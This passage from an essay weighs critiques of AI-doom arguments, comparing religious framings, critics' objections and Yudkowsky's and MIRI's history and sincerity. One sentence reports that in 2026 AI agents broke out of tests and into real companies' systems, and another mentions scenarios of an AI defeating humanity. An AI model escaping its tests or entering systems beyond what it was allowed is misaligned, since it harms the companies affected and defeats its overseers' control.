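Gebru's comparison with religion has the same limits. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness in AI safety, repeats her and Torres's point that the movement, like Christianity, divides the future into utopia and apocalypse. A forecast can resemble a religious story and still be accurate, as a forecast of a large asteroid impact would be. In *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, one participant argues that if an intelligence explosion is a real event, the right ideas for describing it will not much resemble old religious fears, even if controlling it would fulfil old wishes. The participant suspects that Yudkowsky had to write the Sequences partly because people first thought of the religious comparison.

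Becker and the political scientist Dave Karpf make better objections, which address the claim itself. Becker says that no science supports the expectation of superintelligence. Karpf, in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never properly define intelligence. That is a fair criticism of a book, but a machine could outmanoeuvre people even if nobody agreed on what intelligence is. Events have also weakened Bender and Hanna's complaint about "fake scenarios". Their book went to press in late 2024, and in 2026 AI agents broke out of tests and into real companies' systems. Those break-ins are a long way from extinction, but they are harm that AI is doing now, and the doomers had predicted that kind of behaviour.

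Yudkowsky was worried about AI long before there was any money in it, which is a reason to believe that he was sincere. Defenders of the institute sometimes go too far and argue that the worry must therefore be sound. But he was just as sincere, poor and independent in 2000, when he wrongly warned that nanotechnology would destroy the world by about 2010. He was also wrong to expect, as Torres notes, that the institute would build a superintelligence "probably around 2008 or 2010".

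### One charity and one witness

One earlier warning is enough to refute the claim that AI companies invented the fear, but a single case cannot show how often fear attracts money, or why most people who worry about AI do so. Answering those questions would require comparing the institute with similar groups that stayed optimistic, such as Goertzel's projects, and with others whose warnings were unfunded and are now forgotten.

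Concern about AI also had other sources. Good, Joy and Vinge did not get their worries from the institute, and Vinge's writing inspired its founder. Hinton and Bengio spent decades building neural networks, a method Yudkowsky had mocked. Bengio may be less independent than he looks, because Gebru believes he became alarmed after talking to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which is funded by the same circle of donors as MIRI. Agreement among a hundred worried researchers would be much weaker evidence if they had all persuaded one another than if each had reached the worry alone.

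Most worried researchers also disagree with MIRI in important ways, according to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*. They think it much less likely than MIRI does that a single AI will suddenly become able to defeat all of humanity. Many expect several competing AIs to grow more capable over a period of years, with chances to catch them misbehaving. A decisive flaw in Yudkowsky's argument or character would therefore not answer these researchers' concerns.

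The main source for why Yudkowsky changed his mind is his own 2008 essays. Even if he misremembered everything in them, the mailing-list posts of 2002 and 2003 show that he was warning about AI before any of these companies existed, and the plan of 2000 shows that he had wanted to build it.
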